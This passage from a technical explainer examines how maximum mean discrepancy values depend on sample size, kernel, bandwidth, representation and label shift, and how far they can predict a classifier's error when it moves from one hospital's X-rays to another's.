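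But it should not use all its labels on the unusual images, because under a concept shift the classifier can also make more mistakes on X-rays that look just like the first hospital's.

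## Whether one value means the same in two studies

A hospital without labels might use published results to judge whether a classifier will transfer to its data. Suppose it computes an MMD of 0.09 and finds a paper in which a classifier transferred well at 0.12. The lower value suggests a closer match only if the two values are on the same scale. Often they are not, and the simplest reason is that they were computed from different numbers of images.

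### What identical datasets score

A short calculation gives the amount by which self-comparisons raise the biased estimate of squared MMD. Let a be the average score of a point with itself, and b the average score of two independent points from the same distribution. In a source sample of m points, one ordered pair in every m is a self-pair, so the within-sample average comes out, on average, at

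$$\frac{a}{m}+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)b \;=\; b+\frac{a-b}{m}.$$

The target sample of n points gives b + (a − b)/n in the same way. If both samples come from one distribution, the average score between them is b. Subtracting it twice leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{biased estimate}\big]=\Big(\frac1m+\frac1n\Big)(a-b),$$

although the true squared MMD is zero.

With a Gaussian kernel, a is 1, and b depends on the data and the bandwidth. The median heuristic aims to set the bandwidth to the distance between a typical pair of points. The kernel value for that pair is then exp(−½) = 0.61, and treating every pair as typical gives an a − b of about 0.39. This approximation is good when there are many features, because the distances between points are then all much alike. For normal data with the median bandwidth, a − b is 0.40 with ten independent features and 0.44 with one. Other kernels give other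 constants. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Laplace kernel, exp(−d/σ), for points a distance d apart. The Laplace kernel's value at the typical distance is 0.37, so its bias is about 1.6 times that of the Gaussian kernel.

The table applies the 0.39 figure to pairs of samples from the same distribution. The last column is the square root of the column before it.

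| Source points | Target points | Average biased estimate of squared MMD | As MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.13 |

The hospital's 0.09 could therefore be the value for 50 X-rays drawn from exactly the same distribution as the other hospital's 5,000. With 20 X-rays from that distribution, the average value would be above 0.1, the limit for direct transfer that Farooq and colleagues propose for peen forming. With this kernel and 5,000 source images, the average stays below 0.1 only if the target has at least 40 images. To stay below Evidently AI's old default of 0.015, the target would need about 2,700 images, if that default applies to MMD and not its square.

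Sample size has distorted MMD values in research on graph generators, which are models that produce new networks of nodes and edges, such as molecules. Researchers usually judge these models by the MMD between generated and real graphs. *Fast Graph Generation via Autoregressive Noisy Filtration Modeling* (2025) tested the effect of sample size by generating 8,192 graphs from one model and comparing random subsets of them with the same test set, 64 times for each subset size. Small subsets severely overestimated the MMD on average, and the results varied widely from run to run. In *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) found that bias dominates MMD values at 20 to 40 test graphs, the usual benchmark size in this field.

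### Rankings and margins in small samples

When the distributions differ, the biased estimate equals, on average, the true squared MMD plus a source term proportional to 1/m and a target term proportional to 1/n. In a ranking of candidate sources, the target term is nearly the same for all of them, but the source term varies with sample size. Against 50 target points, a source sample of 50 scores 0.016 and one of 5,000 from the same distribution scores 0.008, so the larger sample ranks first only because it is larger. It would still rank first if its distribution were slightly further from the target's. With a single normal feature and a bandwidth of 1, 5,000 points whose mean is 0.2 standard deviations from the target's score about the same as 50 points from the target's own distribution.

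The number of points in the comparison need not be the number that trained the model. The first hospital may have trained its classifier on 100,000 X-rays and agreed to share 50. So although a larger source is usually better to train on, a ranking that errs in favor of sources with more points in the comparison may not favor those with more training data. If size matters, it is better to weigh it separately.

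The same arithmetic limits what an equivalence test can establish. In Liu and Gandy's bootstrap version, the observed MMD plus an allowance for sampling error must be below the margin θ. Take the most favourable case, in which the two distributions are identical and the source sample is unlimited. The observed squared MMD is then about 0.39/n, all of it from the target sample. The allowance estimates how far a sample of n points strays from its own distribution, and the average squared distance there is also 0.39/n. The datasets can therefore be expected to pass only if

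$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.39}{n}}<\theta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac{1.57}{\theta^2}.$$

This gives about 160 target points for a margin of 0.1 and about 630 for a margin of 0.05. With 50 target points, the smallest margin the hospital could expect to certify is 0.18, no matter how many X-rays the other hospital sends.

These are minimum figures, because the allowance is a 95th percentile and not an average. The two are close when there are many features, but not with a single normal feature and a bandwidth of 1, where the hospital would need about 270 images for an even chance of passing. A limited source also raises the requirement, from 160 to about 190 images if the source has 5,000 points and to about 460 if it is no larger than the target.

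### What remains without the bias

The unbiased estimate is better for comparing values between studies because its average does not depend on the sample sizes. But it can be negative, and a negative number has no real square root. A team that wants to report MMD rather than its square might replace negative values with zero, which pushes the average up again. Picking the largest value from several bandwidths, as Krimmel and colleagues do, also pushes it up. They point out that their figures are biased for that reason, even though their formula omits the self-pairs.

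Someone who prefers the biased estimate can draw the same number of points from every source, such as 50 at random. The bias is then nearly equal for all sources and has little effect on their ranking. It is slightly larger for a more varied source, because its points are less alike, which makes b smaller. Drawing only 50 points from a source of 5,000 wastes data, but averaging over many draws recovers most of the lost precision. The values are still not comparable with those from a study that drew 500 points per source.

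Neither remedy removes the random error. Zhong and colleagues give an exact formula for the variance of the unbiased estimate when the samples differ in size:

$$4\Big(\frac{v_P}{m}+\frac{v_Q}{n}\Big)+\frac{2s_P}{m(m-1)}+\frac{2s_Q}{n(n-1)}+\frac{4s_{PQ}}{mn}.$$

v_P and v_Q are the variances of the unscaled witness function over the source points and the target points. The s terms measure how much the kernel scores vary, and they are not zero even when the distributions are identical. Most of the error comes from the smaller sample, as with the error bound in the first section.

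If the mean of a single normal feature differs by half a standard deviation between source and target, and the bandwidth is 1, the true squared MMD is 0.047.

| Source points | Target points | Standard error of the unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.044 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.030 |
| unlimited | 50 | 0.030 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 0.015 |

With 50 target points, two careful teams studying the same pair of hospitals could easily get 0.02 and 0.08.

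If the distributions are identical, the witness function is zero and only the s terms remain. The standard error and the bias are then both roughly proportional to 1/m + 1/n, but their ratio depends on the data. With 5,000 source and 50 target points, both are about 0.008 for one normal feature. For 32 independent normal features, with the bandwidth near the median distance, the bias is still 0.008 but the standard error is only about 0.0015. Using the unbiased estimate therefore helps most when the representation has many features.

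Zhong and colleagues also show how to compute an unbiased estimate of the variance from the samples, so a study can report a standard error next to its MMD. Krimmel and colleagues recommend reporting the variation across subsamples, which serves the same purpose. In their experiments, even estimates without self-pairs varied too much with 20 to 40 graphs to compare models reliably.

### Squares, bandwidths and units

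Two studies could report very different values for the same pair of distributions even with unlimited data, which would remove bias and random error.

The simplest reason one value can mean different things in two studies is that some report MMD and others report its square. O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* that papers on graph generators often treat the squared value as the distance, and their own paper does the same. If a margin of 0.1 refers to the square, the minimum target sample in the calculation above falls from 160 points to 16.

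The bandwidth matters more, and it is harder for a reader to correct for. For any bandwidth σ, the earlier formula for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+2}}\left(1-e^{-\delta^2/(2\sigma^2+4)}\right).$$

The table shows the values for means one standard deviation apart.

| Bandwidth | Squared MMD | MMD |
|---|---|---|
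| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 0.098 |

The MMD between these datasets is just under a cut-off of 0.1 with a bandwidth of 10, but four times the cut-off with a bandwidth of 1. Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Methods for quantifying dataset similarity*, a review of more than 100 such methods, that the estimated MMD is zero at a bandwidth of zero. This is true only of the unbiased estimate. The biased estimate also compares each point with itself, so as the bandwidth shrinks to zero it approaches 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are the sample sizes. For 5,000 and 50 points, that is 0.02, whatever the data are.

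The median heuristic prevents the most extreme bandwidths, but it doesn't make values from two studies comparable. It sets the bandwidth from the pooled sample, so each pair of datasets gets its own, and the result even depends on how many points come from each side. For example, if two normal distributions are ten standard deviations apart and the samples are equally large, about half of all distances are between the two groups, the median distance is about 5, and the squared MMD is 1.6. With 5,000 points from one distribution and 50 from the other, nearly all distances are within the larger group, the median is about 1, and the squared MMD is 1.1. Both are the true values for their bandwidths, so bias doesn't explain the difference. The effect is small in less extreme cases.

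A linear kernel has no bandwidth, but its values are on a different scale from a Gaussian kernel's. For the same pair of distributions with means one standard deviation apart, the linear kernel gives a squared MMD of 1, and the Gaussian kernel at bandwidth 10 gives 0.0097. When the bandwidth is large compared with the distances in the data, the Gaussian value is roughly the linear value divided by the squared bandwidth. If the means of 512 features each differ by one standard deviation, the linear kernel gives 512.

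A linear kernel also changes the scale of the bias, which is proportional to the total variance of the features. With 512 standardised features, 5,000 source points and 50 target points, the biased estimate of squared MMD averages about 10 for identical distributions, which corresponds to an MMD of about 3. The review on peen forming gives its thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 for a linear kernel on network activations, so a team that applied them with 50 target images could judge its data unfit for transfer even if both datasets came from the same distribution.

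The MMD can also depend on the units of the features. Krimmel and colleagues point out that with a linear kernel, rescaling the features rescales the MMD by the same factor. If one team stores pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 255, the second team's MMD will be 255 times as large and its squared MMD 65,025 times as large. With a Gaussian kernel, multiplying all features by 10 has the same effect as dividing the bandwidth by 10. The median heuristic cancels this effect exactly, because the median distance grows by the same factor as the features.

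The median heuristic can't correct for features with different units. Suppose each X-ray has two independent features, and only one of them differs between the hospitals, by one standard deviation. If both features have a standard deviation of 1, the median heuristic gives a squared MMD of 0.11. If the feature that doesn't differ is recorded in units that make its standard deviation 10, it dominates the distances and the squared MMD falls to 0.006. Standardising each feature avoids this, as long as the source's mean and standard deviation are used for both datasets. Standardising each dataset with its own mean and standard deviation removes any difference in means.

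### Five models, five values

Most studies compute MMD on a representation, so the value also depends on the network that produces the representation. For example, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied load monitoring, which means working out how much electricity each appliance in a house uses from the main meter reading, in *Latent abstraction bridge transformer for generalizable nonintrusive load monitoring*. They compared their new model, LAB, with four earlier ones on houses that none of the models had seen in training. For each model, they also computed the squared MMD between its internal features for the training houses and for the unseen houses.

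The last three columns of the table give the F1 score averaged over five appliances. F1 measures how well a model detects when an appliance is on, and a perfect score is 1. UK-DALE and REFIT are household datasets.

| Model | Squared MMD | F1, trained and tested on UK-DALE | F1, trained and tested on REFIT | F1, trained on REFIT, tested on UK-DALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB | 0.0000096 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
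| SGN | 0.00048 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DAE | 0.0012 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| IECA | 0.0035 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| CM | 0.042 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The MMD values differ by a factor of more than 4,000, although the data are electricity readings from the same houses. Liu and colleagues take LAB's low value as a sign that it copes well with the change of house, and LAB had the best average scores. But CM, with by far the largest MMD, came second in every setting on F1 and on the two measures of error in the estimated power. In the first setting, the four earlier models rank in the reverse of the order their MMD values would suggest.

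Part of the explanation may be that the five numbers are on different scales. Liu and colleagues took the encoder's output from three of the models and a convolutional layer's output from the other two, which have no separate encoder. Their article specifies a Gaussian kernel but no bandwidth. If they used one wide bandwidth for all five models, squared MMD would grow with the square of the size of the activations, and activations 66 times larger would explain the whole gap between LAB and CM. A network can also reduce its MMD without learning anything useful, since one that produced the same features for every input would have an MMD of zero.

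LAB's value of 0.0000096 probably comes from the unbiased estimate or from a bandwidth much wider than the distances between points. By the bias formula, the biased estimate with a bandwidth near the typical distance would average that low for identical distributions only with about 82,000 points in each sample. Liu and colleagues estimated the MMD from minibatches, the small random batches used in training. A reader who computes MMD in the usual way, with the biased estimate and that bandwidth, on a few hundred points shouldn't expect a value that low, however good the model.

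### Kernels that reverse a ranking

Even if every candidate in a ranking is compared using the same kernel, bandwidth, representation and sample size, the order may depend on the kernel and bandwidth chosen. Suppose the target is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Source A has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.5, and source B has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.5, the squared MMD is 0.036 for A and 0.094 for B, so A is closer. With a bandwidth of 2, it is 0.034 for A and 0.014 for B, so B is closer. The wider kernel responds mainly to the difference in means, while the narrower one picks up the difference in spread. Both orders are valid, but a classifier might be sensitive to only one of these differences.

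O'Bray and colleagues showed that such reversals happen with real models. They took three popular graph generators, whose developers had each used a different kernel, and labelled them A, B and C to keep attention on the method. They generated graphs with each model for four datasets and turned each generated and test graph into a histogram, for instance of how many connections its nodes have. They then measured the MMD between the generated and test graphs with all three kernels, using parameters from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵.

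On one dataset, changing the kernel but not its parameter changed which model ranked first. On another measure for that dataset, model B was best at every parameter value where the kernel clearly separated the models, but the value the developers had chosen put model A first. On a different dataset, O'Bray and colleagues varied both the kernel parameter and the number of histogram bins, and each of the three models ranked first for some combination, so any of them could have been reported as the best. *Beyond MMD* (2025), which also deals with graph generators, likewise finds that MMD's usefulness depends heavily on the choice of kernel and graph features.

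One of the three kernels was not strictly a kernel. A kernel must correspond to a list of features, and this one, which used a distance between histograms, does not, so the resulting number may not behave like a distance. It had become common because it was much faster to compute than one of the alternatives.

In a second experiment, which involved no models, O'Bray and colleagues made increasingly damaged copies of a set of graphs, for example by adding or removing edges, so they knew which copies were further from the original. A good distance measure should rise steadily with the damage. For the best combinations of kernel and parameter, the correlation between MMD and damage was close to 1. But with many combinations MMD stayed nearly constant until the damage was extreme, and with some it fell as the damage increased.

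This evidence is about graphs, and histograms of graph properties differ a good deal from the features of an image network. Source datasets for transfer also differ from generated samples, which are all meant to match the same target. In both settings, though, the kernel determines which differences affect the discrepancy. A hospital that ranks five classifiers' training sets should at least check whether the order stays the same when it halves and doubles the bandwidth.

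### Giving the number a scale

To make a value easier to interpret, O'Bray and colleagues suggest reporting the MMD between the training and test graphs next to the MMD for each model, because those two sets should be practically indistinguishable. The hospital could similarly split the other hospital's X-rays at random, with as many images in one part as it has of its own, and report the MMD between the parts. But this reference value is not a unit for comparing studies, because with the biased estimate it shrinks as the samples grow, like the threshold of a significance test.

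The other suggestion is to choose the kernel using the damage experiment, which keeps the choice independent of the candidates. The damage can also serve as a unit. If adding a known amount of noise to the source X-rays gives an MMD of 0.05, and the second hospital's images also give 0.05, the two shifts are equally large under this kernel. Another team with a different network and bandwidth could also report its shift as an equivalent amount of noise. However, noise and a new scanner may affect the classifier quite differently at the same MMD.

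Krimmel and colleagues prefer to replace MMD with a measure that has a fixed scale. They train a classifier to tell real graphs from generated ones and test it on graphs it has not seen. From its performance they compute a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The definition uses no kernel, so scores from different sets of features are comparable, and the method keeps the set that best separates the two groups. In one experiment, they varied how many steps a generator took to produce each graph and measured the share of its graphs that had the required structure. The correlation between their score and that share had an absolute value of 0.99, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for the MMD values for five kinds of features.

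The score is hard to use with little data, because half of the data go into training the classifier, and Krimmel and colleagues found that the score became stable only above about 256 samples. It is also a lower bound, so a low score may only mean that the classifier was poor. The score also reaches its maximum whenever the two groups are perfectly separable. If the second hospital's scanner printed a small mark in the corner of every image, a good classifier could always tell the hospitals apart and the score would be close to 1, even if the mark made no difference to any diagnosis.

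## Whether a small discrepancy guarantees a low error

Suppose the hospital has chosen a kernel, bandwidth and sample size, and knows that the MMD between its X-rays and the other hospital's is small. A theorem gives it reason to believe that the classifier will make few mistakes, but only under two assumptions, and the hospital cannot fully check either without diagnoses for its own images.

### The best case for MMD

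Write L(x) for the probability that the classifier misdiagnoses an image with features x. The first assumption is a pure input shift, which makes L the same function at both hospitals. The second is that L belongs to the kernel's function space, the set of functions that one can build from weighted copies of the kernel, and has norm B there. If P is the distribution of source inputs and Q that of target inputs, then

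$$\text{target error}-\text{source error}=\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\mathbb{E}_P[L]=\langle L,\;\mu_Q-\mu_P\rangle$$

$$\le\;\|L\|\,\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|\;=\;B\cdot\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q).$$

The first line holds because the average of a function in the space is its inner product with the kernel mean embedding. The second line holds because an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two errors differ by at most B times the MMD.

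This guarantee is the best theoretical argument for using MMD. It covers every classifier whose loss has a norm of at most B, and it requires no labeled target images. But it is weak unless B or the MMD is very small. With B = 10, an MMD of 0.1 allows a gap of 1, which places no limit on the error rate, since error rates lie between 0 and 1. With the same B, guaranteeing that the error rises by no more than 5 percentage points requires an MMD of at most 0.005, or 0.000025 when squared. By the calculation in the previous section, an equivalence test would need at least 63,000 target images to establish that, even if the distributions were identical and the source data unlimited.

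### How large B is

A B of 10 is not extravagant. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, any function that equals 0 at one point and 1 at another point a distance d away has a norm of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}}}.$$

If the classifier is always right about one image and always wrong about another a tenth of a bandwidth away, B is at least 10.

A wider kernel gives a smaller MMD, but it also raises B. In the previous section's example, increasing the bandwidth from 1 to 10 reduced the MMD from 0.42 to 0.098. If the loss goes from 0 to 1 over one standard deviation, the smallest possible B rises from 1.3 to 10. The theorem's tightest possible bound on the gap therefore rises from about 0.5 to about 1, even though the MMD is about four times smaller.

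For the error rate itself, B is usually infinite, because L normally jumps at the classifier's decision boundary. Every function in the space of a continuous, bounded kernel is continuous, as *An RKHS Approach to Estimation with Sparsity Constraints* (2013) proves. Suppose images near the boundary have a 70 per cent chance of showing pneumonia. The classifier is wrong 30 per cent of the time on the side where it answers "pneumonia" and 70 per cent of the time just across the boundary. L avoids the jump only if the boundary runs exactly where both diagnoses are equally probable, and even then it has a sharp corner there. The Gaussian kernel's space excludes corners too, because its functions are very smooth. *A derivative-free particle method for optimization in Hilbert spaces* (2026) explains that Matérn kernels with a low smoothness setting allow rougher functions. These can have corners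 but not jumps.

Some smooth losses also fall outside the Gaussian kernel's space. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) shows that this space contains no polynomials except zero, not even constants. The missing constants don't matter, because a constant cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. But if a linear model predicts a quantity that is linear in the inputs, its squared error is a polynomial, and the theorem does not apply.

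Minh (2012) showed in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that the space contains a Gaussian-shaped bump only if the bump's bandwidth is more than about 0.71 times the kernel's. If the classifier's mistakes cluster around one kind of image in a narrower bump, B is infinite. For wider bumps, B is finite but can grow very quickly with the number of features. A bump of height 1 with twice the kernel's bandwidth has a norm of 1.2 for one feature and about 750 for 32.

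One can replace a jump in L with a steep slope, giving a function g that lies in the space. The bound becomes the norm of g times the MMD, plus the average difference between g and L on each dataset. A steeper slope reduces the second term but increases the first.

The hospital also cannot easily estimate B. It could ask the first hospital for labelled images, record the classifier's mistakes and fit a smooth function to them. But a Gaussian kernel can fit any finite set of distinct points exactly, so the fitted function can have a finite norm even if L does not. The fit would also be least reliable for the kinds of images that are rare at the first hospital, and these may be common at the second.

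### A difference too fine for the kernel

When B is large, a classifier can fail completely on the target even if the discrepancy is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes an example by Ben-David and colleagues in which source and target points alternate along a line. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. This is a pure input shift because a single rule, based only on whether a point's position is odd or even, gives the right label everywhere. A classifier trained on the source learns to predict 0 and is wrong about every target point.

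With 100 points of each kind evenly spaced over a length of 1, and the bandwidth set to the median distance of about 0.29, the MMD is 0.007. Reducing the bandwidth far below the spacing raises it to only 0.14. The theorem still holds, but the error rises by 1, so B must be at least 140 at the median bandwidth.

Real labels rarely alternate like this, but a diagnosis can depend on a detail that adds little to the distance between images. A hairline fracture changes very few pixels, while a different patient or exposure changes nearly all of them. If the second hospital sees many more hairline fractures and the classifier misses most of them, the extra fractures may barely raise the MMD.

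### A large shift that does no harm

The theorem also doesn't show how much the error rises when the MMD is large. Suppose each X-ray has two independent features, both normal with standard deviation 1. The diagnosis and the classifier depend only on the first. The second might be the brightness of the border, and it averages five standard deviations higher at the second hospital. With a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is 0.66, close to the most that any shift in this feature could produce, and the MMD is 0.81. The error rate is the same at both hospitals, even though this MMD is higher than every fixed cut-off described earlier.

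Computing MMD on the classifier's own features avoids this false alarm, but the first assumption must then hold for those features instead of the images. Two images with the same features must have the same probability of pneumonia, whichever hospital they came from. This condition is harder to satisfy, because a network can give similar features to images that a radiologist would easily tell apart.

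### When the labels change

The first assumption fails under a concept shift. In the extreme case, the two hospitals have identical X-rays but opposite labels, perhaps because one codes pneumonia as 1 and the other as 0. The MMD is 0, but a classifier that was always right at the first hospital misclassifies every X-ray at the second. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw, 2018) gives a more realistic case, in which a model predicts whether patients will recover or develop complications, and doctors later count more conditions as complications. If the wider definition changes the label of 15 per cent of patients, a perfect classifier drops to 85 per cent accuracy while the MMD stays at 0.

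The assumption can fail even if the radiologists agree on every image. Suppose half of the patients in the source data have pneumonia, because someone balanced the training set, but only 10 per cent of the second hospital's patients do. An image that is equally typical of sick and healthy patients has a 50 per cent chance of coming from a patient with pneumonia in the source data, but a 10 per cent chance at the second hospital.

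The standard bound in domain adaptation allows for changes in the labels. Ben-David and colleagues proved it in 2007, and Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it says that for every classifier h of a given type,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+D+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

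Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors. D measures how much the inputs differ, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type achieves on the two datasets. The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves λ, called h*:

1. On the target data, h is wrong at most as often as it disagrees with h*, plus as often as h* is wrong.
2. Whether h and h* disagree about an image does not depend on its label. The rate of disagreement on the target therefore exceeds the rate on the source by at most D.
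3. On the source data, h and h* disagree at most as often as h is wrong, plus as often as h* is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound, which needs no assumption about the labels because λ accounts for any change in them. In the original version, D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Redko and colleagues give a version in which D is the MMD, provided that the loss between any two models has a norm of at most 1 in the relevant kernel space. This condition is a stricter form of the assumption about B.

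Their version also includes the sampling error. For a Gaussian kernel, 95 per cent confidence and m points in each sample, the extra terms add up to about 6.7/√m. With 100 images from each hospital they come to 0.67, and reducing them to 0.05 takes about 18,000 from each.

The more serious obstacle is λ, because it includes the error of h* on the target data, which nobody can measure without target labels. With opposite labels, every classifier is wrong about each image at exactly one of the two hospitals, so λ is 1. The upper bound on the target error is then 0 + 0 + 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Assuming that λ is small means assuming that one classifier would work well at both hospitals, which is a large part of what the hospital wanted to find out.

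Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a quantity that is easier to interpret, the proportion of images that the two hospitals would label differently. It is zero under a pure input shift. The second hospital could estimate it by having its radiologists read a sample of the first hospital's X-rays, but this would take as long as reading a sample of its own and counting the classifier's mistakes.

Any method that has labels only for the source needs a small λ. Redko and colleagues report two theorems by Ben-David and colleagues showing that neither a small distance between the inputs nor a small λ is enough on its own, even if the labelling rule is the same in both datasets. In each case, for any such method, some labelling rule makes it wrong on at least half of the target at least half of the time, however much data it has. This does not contradict the theorem with B, because a limit on B rules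 out labelling rules like the alternating one, for which λ is close to 1.

### Matching the representations

Many transfer methods train a network to make the source and target features alike, often by adding the MMD between them to the training loss. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example showing that a low MMD after such training does not guarantee a low error on the target data.

Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is right about every point in both datasets. If a network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and MMD is zero with any kernel. But the upper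 half now has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse, so any classifier that uses these features is wrong about each value in exactly one dataset. Its source and target errors add up to 1, so a classifier with no source error is wrong about every target point.

Matching reduced the squared MMD, computed with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, from 1.51 to 0, but it raised λ from 0 to 1. If the hospital had relied on MMD, it would have rejected the original data, even though a perfect classifier existed for them, and accepted the matched features, which no classifier could label perfectly.

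*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs another failure, in which a classifier trained on the source alone transfers successfully, but matching the features makes it worse than random guessing. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that λ was much higher for the features of a network trained to make the two datasets indistinguishable than for those of an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that matching can introduce an unobservable error, and that adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities.

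Matching the feature distributions forces some error when the proportions of the labels differ. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier diagnoses pneumonia in the same share of patients at both. If half of the source patients and 10 per cent of the target patients have pneumonia, that share must be wrong for at least one hospital, and the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers imperfect matches, but it is looser and gives a minimum of about 7 points here.

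The effect also appeared in experiments with three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, in which the proportions of the ten digits differ. The networks were trained to recognise the digits while making the source and target features hard to tell apart, as measured by a second network instead of MMD. Accuracy on the target rose rapidly within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, even though accuracy on the source kept improving. Someone monitoring only the source accuracy and the match between the features would have trained for too long.

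### Comparing labels as well as inputs

The guarantee becomes much stronger if one compares images together with their diagnoses. Define a kernel on pairs that equals k(x, x′) when the two labels are the same and 0 when they differ. The classifier's loss is a function of the pair, so the error changes by at most B times the MMD between the two joint distributions, where B is now the norm of the loss on pairs. Nothing has to be assumed about how the labels depend on the inputs. With this kernel,

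$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{joint}}=\sum_{c}\big\|\pi^S_c\,\mu^S_c-\pi^T_c\,\mu^T_c\big\|^2,$$

where π_c is the share of class c in the source or target and μ_c is the kernel mean embedding of its inputs. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Discriminative Joint Probability Maximum Mean Discrepancy (DJP-MMD) for Domain Adaptation*, use a sum of this form to train transfer methods, and subtract a similar sum over pairs of different classes to keep the classes apart. Most earlier methods added the MMD between all the inputs to the MMDs within each class, which leave out the shares π_c.

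An example shows what the three versions measure. Suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia, and each X-ray has one feature, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for healthy patients, a mean of 2 for sick ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The classifier diagnoses pneumonia when the feature is above 1, and is right 84 per cent of the time. The table gives the squared MMD for a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 after each of three changes at the second hospital.

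| Change at the second hospital | All inputs | Within each class | Joint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels are swapped | 0 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 16% |
| A new scanner raises the feature by 1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 74% |
| Only 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 | 84% |

The MMD on the inputs alone ranks the datasets in exactly the wrong order, with the smallest discrepancy where accuracy is lowest and the largest where it is highest. The MMD within each class gives the right order. It ignores the change in the share of sick patients, which does no harm here because the classifier is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients. The joint MMD is larger for that change than for the new scanner. A high joint MMD, like a high MMD on the inputs, does not show that the classifier will do badly.

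The appropriate version also depends on the direction of causation. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a theorem by Veitch and colleagues that features should match within each class when the label causes the data, and overall when the data cause the label. Pneumonia causes the shadow on the X-ray, so by this rule the hospital should compare the datasets separately for sick and healthy patients.

But the hospital has no diagnoses for its own images. The usual substitute is a guess from a classifier trained on the source. Zhang and Wu use this approach, as does *HADUA* (2026), a method for recognising emotions across different people. The guesses cannot reveal a concept shift, because they come from the old labelling rule. If the X-rays are identical but the labels are opposite, a classifier that is perfect on the source would divide the target images into the same two groups as the source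 images, and the MMD within each class would again be 0.

Guessed labels can also increase a network's bias during training. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) describes this in a network that estimates the energy of particle events, where the MMD is computed between source and target events with similar predicted energy. If the network's predictions for the target are biased, the MMD compares target events with source events whose true energy is different. Training then makes the features of these mismatched events more alike, which increases the bias and makes the next comparison worse.

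Using a few true labels avoids this problem but gives rough estimates. If the hospital labels 100 X-rays and 10 of them show pneumonia, comparing each X-ray with itself alone adds about 0.04 to the biased estimate of squared MMD for the sick patients. The hospital could also use those 100 labels to count the classifier's mistakes directly. The MMD within each class is then more useful for finding out why the accuracy fell.

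### Matching inputs without matching answers

A recent simulation separates the two kinds of matching. Zhang, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching*, predict a number y from five input features. With s standing for a fixed weighted sum of the features, the average answers are:

| Dataset | Average y for given inputs | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
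| First source | sin(s) + 1 | mean 1, variance 1 |
| Second source | 2 cos(s) + 1 | mean 1, variance 1 |
| Target | sin(s)/3 − 3 | mean 0, variance 0.25 |

Both the inputs and the answers change, so there is an input shift and a concept shift. Giving more weight to source points that resemble the target can correct the input shift. A perfect correction would reduce the MMD between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs to zero, but a model that had learned the first source's rule perfectly would still predict about 4 units too high on the target. Its mean squared error would be about 16.5, compared with 0.3 for a model that always answered −3.

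The method in the paper corrects the answers as well. For each source, it trains a model that generates plausible answers for any input. It then uses labelled target points to find the combination of these answers, plus a constant, that best fits the target, and adds the source inputs to the training data with the corrected answers. The paper's error bound has separate terms for mistakes in weighting the inputs and in matching the answers. The matching term includes a transfer bias, which remains however much data there is if no combination of the sources' answers reproduces the target's.

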